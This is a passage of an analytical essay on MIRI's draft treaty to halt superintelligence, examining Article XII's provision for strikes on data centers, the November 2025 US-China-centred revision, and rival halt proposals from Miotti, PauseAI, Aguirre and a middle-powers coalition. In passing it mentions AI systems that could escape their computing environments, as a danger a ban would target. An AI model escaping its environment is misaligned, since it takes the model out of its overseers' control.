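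The strikes also failed to settle the matter. President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, but on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Their opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran retaliated against several countries that were not taking part. By the end of March, nearly 2,000 people had died across the region, according to D'Alessandra. The American government said at various times that the war was to protect Iranian protesters, to change the regime and to defend itself.

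McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*, reports that the United States described its actions as "necessary and proportionate" in its letter to the Security Council. Article XII sets the same standard. A government could probably produce a Protective Action Statement just as easily, so the article's limits on force would depend on the Executive Council's willingness to punish a powerful member.

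Yudkowsky had cited Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor as a precedent in 2023, but MIRI's notes on Article XII do not mention it. It would have been an inconvenient example, because the Security Council condemned the attack twelve days later by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favour (voting record in UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, 1981). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981) calls the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter and declares Iraq entitled to redress.

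The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the entire inspection system. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not joined, and had accepted international inspections that the inspectors reported were working satisfactorily. The same objection bears directly on an AI treaty. If any member could bomb an inspected data center based on its own intelligence, other countries might reasonably wonder what they gained by admitting inspectors. A country caught hiding its chips would have a much weaker claim to protection from attack than Iraq did.

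### The best reply for the drafters

The UN Security Council can authorise force when it finds a threat to peace, even if no armed attack has occurred. MIRI cites this power in its notes as a precedent for Protective Actions. The Council's binding decisions apply to every UN member, including those outside the AI treaty. Its permanent members could agree to authorise force if world leaders came to fear superintelligence as the draft assumes.

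The law could also change. Gill objects to a right of forcible counterproliferation because nearly all states would have to accept it, and they do not. If nearly all states joined a treaty containing Article XII, they would formally accept something close to that right. Abecassis, who helped write the November version, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and points out that former enemies have formed such coalitions against urgent common threats.

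A more modest defence is that some uses of force are excusable without being lawful. In his Lieber Institute article, Gill offers as possible examples the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor. He judges that in each case there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement and the force went no further than the emergency required. Article XII sets much the same conditions. If sanctions had failed and a coalition destroyed one data center and then stopped, most governments might tolerate it, particularly if they feared that data center themselves.

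These replies are most convincing when a broad coalition acts in the open. They do little to justify an attack by a single government on secret evidence, which Article XII also permits. MIRI could have required approval from the Security Council, or at least from the treaty's Executive Council, except in emergencies. One permanent member can veto a Security Council resolution, which is a reason not to rely on that body alone. The Executive Council has no veto, so it is harder to see why a state with several weeks to spare should not need its approval first.

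### A non-party with 10,000 chips

Suppose a country outside the treaty is running 10,000 H100s in one building, and foreign intelligence services have found the site. The treaty encourages but does not require parties to help look for such sites abroad. Only parties have to declare their chips, so the country has broken no promise by leaving its own off the register. The parties would still regard the site as illegitimate, because Article I reserves potentially dangerous quantities of AI chips for them.

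Before attacking, the members need credible evidence that the country is using the chips, or is about to use them, to work towards superintelligence. Having the chips is not enough. Satellites might show the building and its power supply but not the software. An informant or a successful hack could reveal a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty presumes is aimed at superintelligence. With 10,000 chips, the run would pass that threshold in one to three days, depending on how efficiently it used them.

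If the country were a member, it would have five days to explain itself and might have to admit inspectors. Neither rule applies to a non-party. The Executive Council may ask it for information, but it may decline to answer. The treaty thus provides the least procedure for the country most likely to be attacked, although the members could still offer talks, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend in their book.

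Whether sanctions must precede force depends on how "time-sensitive" is read. The exception will apply to almost every large hidden cluster if the term refers to the legal threshold, but much more rarely if it refers to the danger of an actual superintelligence. A government that wanted to strike could plausibly call a three-day training run an emergency. But the run would still be far smaller than GPT-4's when it crossed the legal limit, and would need years to match the largest known one. Unless the country had found a far more efficient method, the members would have time to impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council.

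If sanctions fail, any member may use force. It might begin with a cyberattack, but the developers could restore a saved copy of the model and continue. Seizing the chips would mean sending soldiers into the country. An airstrike would destroy the hardware and possibly kill the staff. The attacking government would then have to announce its purpose, name the building and explain what would lead it to end the attack.

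The treaty would bind the other members not to punish a measured attack, but it would not bind the country attacked. Under the UN Charter, that country would have a strong case that it was the victim of an armed attack, and it could invoke Article 51 to defend itself and ask its allies for help. The treaty does not commit the other members to defend the state that carried out the strike, and it contains no plan for a nuclear response.

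The agency could certify that the work had stopped only if the country let its inspectors in. If the country refused, the attacking government would have to judge for itself whether the threat was over. The Executive Council would review the strike afterwards, and could penalise the attacker if the Council thought more sanctions would have been enough. Meanwhile, the country could try to buy or smuggle more chips and rebuild somewhere harder to find.

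## The November 2025 revision: a text built around the United States and China

In the September draft, a council of fifteen governments would review every attack on a data center. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text in November 2025 that gives this task to two governments, the United States and China. The team left Article XII, which covers the use of force, almost unchanged. But it rebuilt the institutions that order inspections, settle disputes and review attacks, so Article XII would work differently.

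One of the drafters explained in an online discussion that the September treaty had relied on a highly centralised international authority, and that the team now preferred to leave most of the verification to the main powers and their intelligence agencies. The drafters also renamed the treaty an "agreement", a change the same drafter called mostly rhetorical.

### From fifteen governments to two

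The table compares the November arrangements with those in the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Other parties | One vote each in a yearly Conference of the Parties | No vote; the council may invite some to its discussions |
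| Technical work | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body, whose decisions either council member can veto |
| Verification | Led by the agency | Separate American and Chinese efforts, with help from the technical body |
| Surprise inspections | Council majority | Council consensus |
| Amendments | Any party can block one | Council consensus is enough |
| Regular budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

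The Coalition Technical Body must pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. The people who interview AI researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations also come from those two countries, even if the organisation is in Canada or India. In the September version, the agency's own staff would have done both jobs.

Scher and colleagues justify the arrangement on the grounds that most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect that the two countries, if worried enough, could bring in or suppress every other potential developer. More countries can join the council later, but the consensus rule would give each of them a veto.

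The consensus rule also makes it easier for the United States or China to sign, because other members can no longer outvote them, as they could have under the September version. One reader of the report asked what superpower would give power to a body and never be able to take it back, and recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected such an arrangement for nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

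Smaller countries give up more. If the United States and China agree, they can amend the text for everyone. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. If a country disliked an amendment, such as one adding new grounds for a Protective Action, its only option would be to leave, on the same harsh terms as in September.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They think the current course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. The safeguards they suggest include multilateral controls, but the November draft has fewer of those than the previous one.

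### Reviewing an American or Chinese strike

In Article XII, the drafters mainly updated the names of institutions and removed the report to the Conference of the Parties, which no longer exists. As before, any party may attack without asking the council first, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, and a proposal without consensus fails. The article does not require a member to recuse itself when the council judges its conduct. If the United States bombed a data center in a third country and China thought sanctions would have been enough, the United States could block any finding or penalty by withholding its agreement. China could do the same after a strike of its own. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that reviewing a past attack is not a proactive decision, but Article III provides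 no other voting rule for such a case.

The veto may also affect when an attack has to end. The technical body can end an attack by certifying that the forbidden work has stopped, a power MIRI gave the agency in September, but each council member can veto the body's decisions. If a certificate counts as a decision, the United States could veto it and continue its own operation after inspectors had concluded that the operation was no longer necessary.

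A French or Indian strike would face a real review unless the United States or China chose to protect the attacker. So the council would have the least control over the United States and China, which are among the countries best able to destroy a distant data center.

The consensus rule also causes trouble before an attack, because it lets either power veto the council's peaceful measures against it. Suppose China suspected a secret training run at an American military base. Under the September version, the council could have ordered an inspection with eight of its fifteen votes. Under the November version, the United States has to approve the inspection of its own base. It can also block a finding that it broke the agreement and any order to give up chips. China would have to rely on what its spies and the technical body had learned. It could then impose sanctions, leave the agreement or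 act under Article XII, which allows an attack without a vote.

In the draft's defence, a majority vote probably would not have got inspectors into an American base if the American government objected. The drafters' precedents are the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, which left each side to judge for itself whether the other was complying. If the United States refused to admit inspectors, China would be alarmed, and the United States would know that China could restart its own program. Two nuclear powers would probably restrain each other in this way.

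It is a weaker reason to give them a veto over the review of strikes on third countries. A formal finding would have given other governments grounds for sanctions, even if the attacker ignored it. Under Article XII, parties are not to punish a "measured" attack. Without a finding, each government would have to decide for itself whether an attack by a superpower was measured.

### Adoption in stages

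In September, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advised governments against smaller first steps that would only keep open the option of a halt, because the situation was already out of hand. MIRI's governance team was working on proposals for governments that wanted such steps anyway. The November report includes a possible path with six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
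2. The two governments set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centers, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
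6. They build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates. They argue that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that governments can start now even though they are not ready to accept the whole agreement. Neither government would have to endorse Article XII before the fourth stage. However, both would reveal the locations of their data centers in the second stage, before agreeing to any limits on attacking those sites.

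Slow negotiations would also weaken the limits. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, then after three years of talks a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the talks began. The negotiators would then have to lower the ceiling or accept much more capable models.

### Where the report mentions airstrikes

The drafters discuss force more openly in some places than in others. In their announcement of the report, Scher and colleagues wrote that the coalition must "act as needed" to ensure that outside countries cooperate. They named access to AI infrastructure as an incentive, and sanctions and visa bans as pressure, but did not mention military action.

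Scher and colleagues go a little further in the report's main text. They write that enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, after which countries could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt, slow or impede the work. They add that countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms control agreements, but give no example there.

Article XII in the appendix covers military action against AI hardware. In their notes, the drafters describe "narrowly targeted airstrikes" as a last resort after all other diplomacy has failed. The notes are stricter than the article, which lets a state skip diplomacy in an emergency. The report's two versions differ in some definitions, but the passage on airstrikes is the same in both.

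In July 2026, Scher and colleagues published the report in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They kept the phrase about other means but left out the appendices. A note on the first page directs readers to the full paper online. Readers of only the proceedings version might guess that the agreement allows military force, but they would not find it stated.

Authors often shorten a long report for a conference, and the note makes the full text easy to find. But lack of space doesn't explain the vague wording, since "including military force" would have added three words. The vagueness also seems inconsistent with the drafters' own case for being explicit about force. They were less direct about the provision in the places where most readers would start, though they weren't hiding it, since MIRI had mentioned it in its short summary of May 2026.

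### Defeating a threat or deterring it

MIRI published two essays to accompany the report. One of them, *The Coalition* (2025), develops the comparison with military alliances that Abecassis has used to defend the agreement. Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry to fight Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that if American and Chinese leaders came to see superintelligence as at least as dangerous as Nazi Germany, they could cooperate against it without resolving their other disputes.

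MIRI writes that these coalitions, unlike mutual defence pacts such as NATO, are "not about deterring threats, but about defeating them". It imagines a world in which one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In this scenario, some other governments and companies oppose a halt, and a few of them expect superintelligence to bring them unlimited wealth and power. MIRI thinks nobody can deter those few, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to succeed.

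The drafters' notes to Article XII call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", even against actors who wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition*, by contrast, describes these actors as impossible to deter.

The two positions partly fit together. If a country cannot get chips, its project will fail, and its leaders may not bother to start. Later in the same essay, MIRI also lists the threat of enforcement among the coalition's tools. But the positions differ in how much force they imply. Airstrikes should be very rare if threats usually work, but if some governments will continue regardless, the coalition has to expect to carry out strikes, and perhaps to repeat them when the target rebuilds. Yudkowsky's hope that other countries would predict the force and avoid it depends on their leaders responding to warnings.

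None of the seven historical alliances MIRI cites lasted more than ten years, but a halt could need to last decades. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and it wants members to plan for what follows, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods during the Second World War. But an AI coalition would have no enemy whose surrender could end the danger, and its two leading members, the United States and China, would also be the countries most able to build superintelligence.

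### Countries that stay outside

The second essay addresses the objection that a halt would give the lead to whichever country refused to join. MIRI accepts that one such country could undo everyone else's caution, and describes other ways outsiders would weaken the coalition. Members could secretly move forbidden research abroad, and AI researchers could emigrate. Companies outside the agreement could undercut companies that had to follow its rules. Members would also have to pay for monitoring outsiders, which would be hardest for small economies.

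MIRI wants to bring these countries in with rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and wealthy members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members could refuse to import AI services from countries that stayed out. Those countries would also get no new chips, and their existing ones would gradually break or become obsolete. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art replacements.

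Better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, but MIRI expects this to take many years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a country with a hundredth of the computing power it needed would catch up in a little over four years. A country with few chips for experiments would probably improve its algorithms more slowly, so MIRI's estimate is plausible if the research ban holds everywhere else.

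If a country persisted, MIRI would want the coalition to escalate gradually from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy models, hardware and development programs. The essay gives this order as MIRI's preference, but Article XII of the agreement does not rank the forceful measures, so a government would not have to try a cyberattack before sending bombers.

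MIRI also wants people who do dangerous AI research to risk arrest, even if they move to a country outside the agreement. MIRI does not explain who would arrest them there. Member states could arrest them if they visited, but an uncooperative host country would be unlikely to extradite them. The threat of arrest would still give the coalition a way to deter a small research group that has no data center to attack.

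MIRI again cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, although sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program and Iran's opponents have had to sabotage its program repeatedly. MIRI acknowledges that doubts about enforcement could also destroy the agreement. If members discovered that another country was racing towards superintelligence and were not sure they could stop it, they might abandon the halt and join the race. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

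### Research limits, exit conditions and a rival plan

Readers raised several other objections online, and the drafters answered some of them. One reader asked how to define the forbidden research, and suggested that developers could declare a narrow task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and that governments could ban any system that still worked well when copied into another field. The same reader worried that the committee in charge would face heavy pressure to relax the rules.

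A drafter replied that the team did not yet have good answers about the details and might work on them next. The revision adds a list of approved techniques, the only ones allowed in training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. This makes training easier to check but does not settle which research is illegal. The gap is serious because violations of the research rules can justify a Protective Action, so governments would have to accept a right to use force before anyone had worked out what those rules prohibit.

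Another reader thought the limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites was too strict, because matching the largest known training run with 16 chips would take far longer than the halt was likely to last. The reader proposed 64 chips, which would need about 50 years to match that run even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. A drafter pointed out that the agreement's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used in that run. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, they would also reach the reader's tenfold allowance in about two years.

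The longest argument was about a rival proposal, which its supporters call Plan A or controlled takeoff. Under this plan, governments would gain control of the AI race, then keep developing more capable systems slowly and use them for safety research. One supporter objected that MIRI's research ban would slow alignment work, because researchers learn from experiments on capable models and can use those models as assistants. The supporter also thought a long halt would be fragile, and said agreements of this kind had often collapsed in war games.

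A defender of the halt replied that the two plans were closer than they looked, because governments that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a full halt. Another participant expected the international body to give safety researchers more computing power if independent experts agreed they needed it. Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

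The Plan A supporter also complained that MIRI had no clear way to end the halt. The defender answered that the governing body could relax the rules once developers presented a credible case that a system was safe. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for this:

- alignment researchers have succeeded for years at solving related problems
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence
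- governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- an internationally monitored project does the development cautiously

None of these conditions is binding, and the drafters expect world leaders to settle the details. Under the November rules, the halt could not end unless both the United States and China agreed that it was safe to proceed. China could withdraw after a year's notice, but if it then started to build a superintelligence that it believed to be safe, Article XII would allow any remaining party to attack the project.

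## How other advocates of a halt handled enforcement, 2024 to 2025

Article XII would let any member of MIRI's agreement attack a forbidden AI project. Most other campaigners for a ban on superintelligence relied on treaties, inspectors and controls built into chips, and did not propose allowing attacks. The main exception was a group of researchers who suggested in late 2025 that countries without leading AI companies should unite against the United States and China.

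### A treaty with no force clause

An earlier model for these proposals dates from November 2023, eight months after Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, drafted it with Akash Wasil. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems, including military ones, that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. MIRI proposed the same limit two years later. Under the 2023 draft, developers of smaller systems, down to 10²¹ FLOP, would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. The draft would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing power they need.

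Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved, and wanted the parties to review them in Geneva at least once a year. His definition of FLOP covers only 32-bit operations, but developers do most large training runs at 16-bit precision or lower. Read literally, the ceiling would miss most of the computation it was meant to limit, even before algorithms improved.

Each party promises "to take appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty". It must declare large concentrations of advanced chips, regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it exceeds the cap, and report anyone it suspects of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. The parties agree to negotiate over an international agency to verify compliance, but the treaty does not create one. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), has an international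 body called MAGIC enforce the cap. In its scenario, most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but they did not.

The treaty does not provide for force. Members settle disputes by negotiation "or by other peaceful means". The Security Council could authorise military action after receiving a report, but it already has that power. The treaty also has no provision for countries that do not join. It would take effect once two states had ratified it, so at first nearly every country could be a non-member. A member could leave on six months' notice and keep its chips, whereas MIRI's proposal would require a departing state to give up its large clusters first.

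### Plans that assume agreement

Miotti later founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In late 2024, he and his colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the first phase, governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from their computing environments, and would license large models. National regulators would enforce these rules, backed by a treaty. The second phase would create international institutions to stop the ban from failing because of rivalry between countries or "rogue development by state and non-state actors".

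The plan's summary calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", because acting unilaterally would create its own dangers. This is hard to reconcile with Article XII, which permits unilateral attacks. But a coordinated response could still include force, and the summary mentions neither sanctions nor military action.

Miotti explained the 20-year figure in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He chose a number partly to check whether the measures, if governments adopted them all, would stop superintelligence for that long. To pass this test, a plan needs some way to deal with a determined government that refuses to cooperate. One critic, who examined the plan from China's point of view, found that it mostly left out enforcement and political incentives.

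The interviewer also raised the objection that a body able to stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and that people are glad of this. His answer is good for individuals and companies, which a government can police, but less helpful for governments, since several have built nuclear weapons against the wishes of the existing nuclear powers.

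Miotti also co-wrote *The Compendium*, from the same period, with Leahy, Alfour and colleagues. They wrote it because they felt the debate lacked a "comprehensive worldview" document that collected the main arguments about the race to build human-level AI and how to avoid a catastrophe. Its advice is mostly for people outside government, who could not enforce a ban. One co-author said they had cut a closing section on how civic action, communication and coordination would add up to preventing extinction.

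In October 2024, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty under which nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. The ban would apply to a model with more than 10¹² parameters, a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or any system its developers expected to outperform GPT-4. If alignment proved impossible, the ban would be permanent.

PauseAI proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would approve new training runs and deployments. Inspectors would track chips, visit data centers and factories, monitor energy use and trace funding. PauseAI also foresees a time when someone could train a superintelligence on consumer hardware, and suggests limits on publishing better algorithms and on improving chips. It compares the limits on publishing to existing bans on illegal pornography.

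PauseAI names no penalty for a country that refuses to sign its proposed treaty. It writes that the treaty "needs to be signed by all UN member states", which would leave almost no countries outside it to punish. But a government that has signed can still cheat, and PauseAI explains in detail how to detect cheating without specifying how to respond to it.

### Controls built into the chips

Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and head of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much looser limit in his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human. He would cap the computation behind any AI model at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling and about twice the largest known training run. He would also limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Companies could keep the models they already had. He would add strict legal liability for systems that combine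 high capability, generality and autonomy, which in some cases could extend to criminal charges against individuals.

In Aguirre's plan, the United States and China each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, then make an agreement with other countries that includes strong verification and enforcement. Each government could apply the rules to its own companies, so the plan would not require a world enforcement agency. He writes that the limits would take international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

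Aguirre relies on hardware to enforce the halt. Engineers can build a chip that connects only to approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster. They can also build one that performs a set amount of computation and then waits for a new licence. Whoever issues the licences could stop a training run by withholding one, without sending inspectors or bombers. Aguirre expects such controls to prevent cheating by companies and even by countries. They would work best on countries that import their chips, since a government that made its own could leave the controls out. Older chips do not have these controls.

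The essay treats force as a danger of the race. Aguirre expects a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to sabotage the rival's training runs or attack its chip factories, and he thinks this would probably end in a catastrophic war. Hendrycks and his co-authors had described much the same standoff as a source of stability. Aguirre also doubts that outsiders can stop a major power from developing a technology it badly wants, because past attempts have a poor record. He notes that militaries have not bred cloned soldiers, but that this was their own choice. If he is right, a ban imposed on the United States or China would probably fail, and a ban would be reliable only if both countries wanted it.

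### A statement anyone could sign

On 22 October 2025, between MIRI's two drafts, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not specify who should impose the prohibition or what should happen to a country that ignores it.

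The signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

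The signatories did not all read the statement the same way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Signing the statement is therefore weak evidence that someone supports a treaty, and no evidence that they support airstrikes.

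### How middle powers would pressure the United States and China

The proposal closest to Article XII starts from the position of countries that are too weak to win the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI systems have automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead will keep growing until it can overpower everyone else. A middle power might ally itself with one of the superpowers and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The researchers call this the "Vassal's Wager", and it offers no protection if the superpower loses control of its AI.

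In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, "without assuming initial cooperation by superpowers". The coalition would press other countries to accept a verification system such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's agreement, which cover training runs, chips and research. Amadori and colleagues write their own rules for enforcement but do not draft new limits on training and chips.

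Members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would increase from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to a broad embargo and finally to complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the red lines and the penalty for each in advance, so an offender could predict the response. All the members would act at once, so the offender would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

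None of this would begin until the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, signing would require little of a government. Rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

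A coalition of that size might badly hurt a superpower if it included the right members. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht accepts that countries important to the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development. But he says using it would be economically suicidal, and they might do so only if they felt desperate.

Amadori and his colleagues expect the coalition to become more attractive as it grows, since members can trade with each other and outsiders lose markets. Eventually one superpower might join to damage the other. If China joined, for example, the United States would face an embargo by China as well as the middle powers, and might decide that it was better off joining too. Instead of racing to build superintelligence, countries would hurry to join the agreement so as not to be the last one outside it. This depends on both governments still caring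 more about trade than about winning the race to superintelligence.

### The role of military deterrence

The authors concede that they may not. A government that believes it is close to superintelligence, and expects it to bring total victory, may accept enormous losses for a few years. To cover that case, the agreement would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack". Members could then claim a right to defend themselves before the research succeeded.

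Amadori and his colleagues want the members to declare that the most dangerous research counts as an armed attack. This is a bolder legal claim than the one in Article XII, which leaves open how a training run could count as one. The declaration might prevent the members from condemning each other, but it would not bind the United States or China.

The two plans also differ over who decides. The middle powers would tie their countermeasures to red lines and apply them together, which is a real restraint if it also covers military action. But the middle-power plan describes self-defence as a right that members may claim in extreme cases, and such a right usually belongs to each state separately.

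The greatest difference from Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the balance of power. In the book, a coalition of great powers warns a lone holdout. Here, the weaker countries would threaten the two strongest, which both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate against any member they chose. The agreement lets members share the cost of a trade war, but the damage from a missile strike would be harder to share. The threat might still have some effect, because damaging a data center is much easier than defeating a country, and even a delay could give other governments time to act.

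In an online discussion, one of the authors suggested that if the superpowers pressed on, harsh sanctions could slow their AI projects while the middle powers became "more serious with their military deterrence". The author thought this deterrence had a good chance of working, but expected the coalition to have to use at least some of its conditional penalties. The author did not say which weapons the middle powers would need or how they would survive retaliation.

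### Picking off the members one at a time

A commenter in the same discussion doubted that the coalition would hold together long enough to test any of this. The plan assumes that members absorb retaliation together, but the United States can deal with each of them separately and make it attractive to leave early, and China has methods of its own. A government facing a tariff on its main export, or the loss of American military protection, would have to weigh that immediate harm against a danger many of its voters have never heard of.

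The author called this a good point and said the team had not had time to address it in the first version. One possible remedy was a very heavy penalty for members that defect. This could make a government hesitate to leave, but also to join, and the penalty would weaken with each country that left. If the largest members left first, the remaining members might have too little trade to punish anyone.

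The author's other answer was that the leaders would have to be deeply convinced of the danger, and the author admitted that more superficial motives would be easy to break. A prime minister might think that even the best outcome of the race is an America so powerful that it effectively dismantles every other state. That leader would see little value in an American offer of better trade terms, because the country would not survive to benefit from them. This reasoning is sound for a leader who believes the premise, but the coalition needs such leaders in countries with a fifth of the world's output at the same time, and it needs their successors to agree.

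Leicht is more critical of the plan. He calls it "admirably honest" about what middle powers would have to do to stop the superpowers, including threatening to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. But he objects that it requires countries to commit everything, leaves them no way out, and greatly rewards the first to defect. In his view, governments that are short of money and worried about their own standing will not use what leverage they have on a global mission. He would rather they prepared for the effects of AI at home, such as criminal misuse and lost jobs.

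His criticism also applies to the Statement on Superintelligence. He regards the middle-powers plan as the only realistic account of how to achieve what the statement seems to call for. That claim is too strong if the United States and China might one day choose a ban themselves, as Aguirre hopes. But the statement's supporters still need a view on what to do if either country refuses.

### Why the proposals differ

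The table sets the proposals beside Article XII.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would enforce it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Each member at home; later an agency | Absent; reports go to the Security Council |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence, for at least 20 years | National regulators and new international institutions | Not mentioned in the summary |
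| PauseAI, 2024 | General AI beyond GPT-4, unless proven safe | An international agency | Absent |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | AI above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ operations a second | Governments, through law and chip controls | Described as a danger of the race |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence, until there is consensus and public support | Nobody named | Absent |
| Amadori and colleagues, 2025 | Dangerous AI research outside a verification system | A coalition of middle powers | Named, as self-defence in extreme cases |
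| Article XII, 2025 | Work aimed at superintelligence | Any member | Named, including military strikes |

The length and purpose of the documents explain some of this. A one-sentence petition has no room for an escalation ladder. But Miotti and MIRI both wrote treaties with the same ceiling on training, and only MIRI's has a clause on force. Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and MIRI acknowledges that agreements of this kind often leave force unstated, so MIRI departed from normal practice by including it.

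Miotti and Aguirre also sound nearly as certain of the danger as Yudkowsky, so a milder view of it does not explain why neither asks governments to prepare for airstrikes. Miotti said in his interview that if anybody on the planet could simply go ahead and develop superintelligence, "I believe we will die". Aguirre thinks that humans could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors.

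None of the advocates who left out force says they did so to avoid frightening politicians or losing signatures, though some may have. Amadori and his colleagues, who included force, accept that their measures depart from established custom. They argue that AI requires this because, unlike nuclear weapons, it may give one winner a permanent advantage rather than lead to a stable balance of terror.

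How much each plan relies on force corresponds more closely to what its author assumes about the great powers. PauseAI assumes that every country will sign, and Aguirre assumes that Washington and Beijing will decide against superintelligence before they negotiate, so neither plan relies much on force. The middle-powers plan starts with both superpowers refusing, and MIRI wrote Article XII for countries that refuse or cheat after the superpowers have agreed. Leicht attributes the middle-powers plan to Conjecture, where Miotti wrote his treaty, and ControlAI, which Miotti founded. Within two years, the same small circle had produced both Miotti's treaty, which settles disputes by peaceful means, and the middle-powers plan, which provides for pre-emptive self-defence.

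Miotti has since left more room for force. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he argued that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and adopt a national policy of preventing its development everywhere. He wrote that the industry's sheer size makes "monitoring, and potential intervention, possible", but perhaps only for a few more years.

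## Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force and MIRI's summary, 2026

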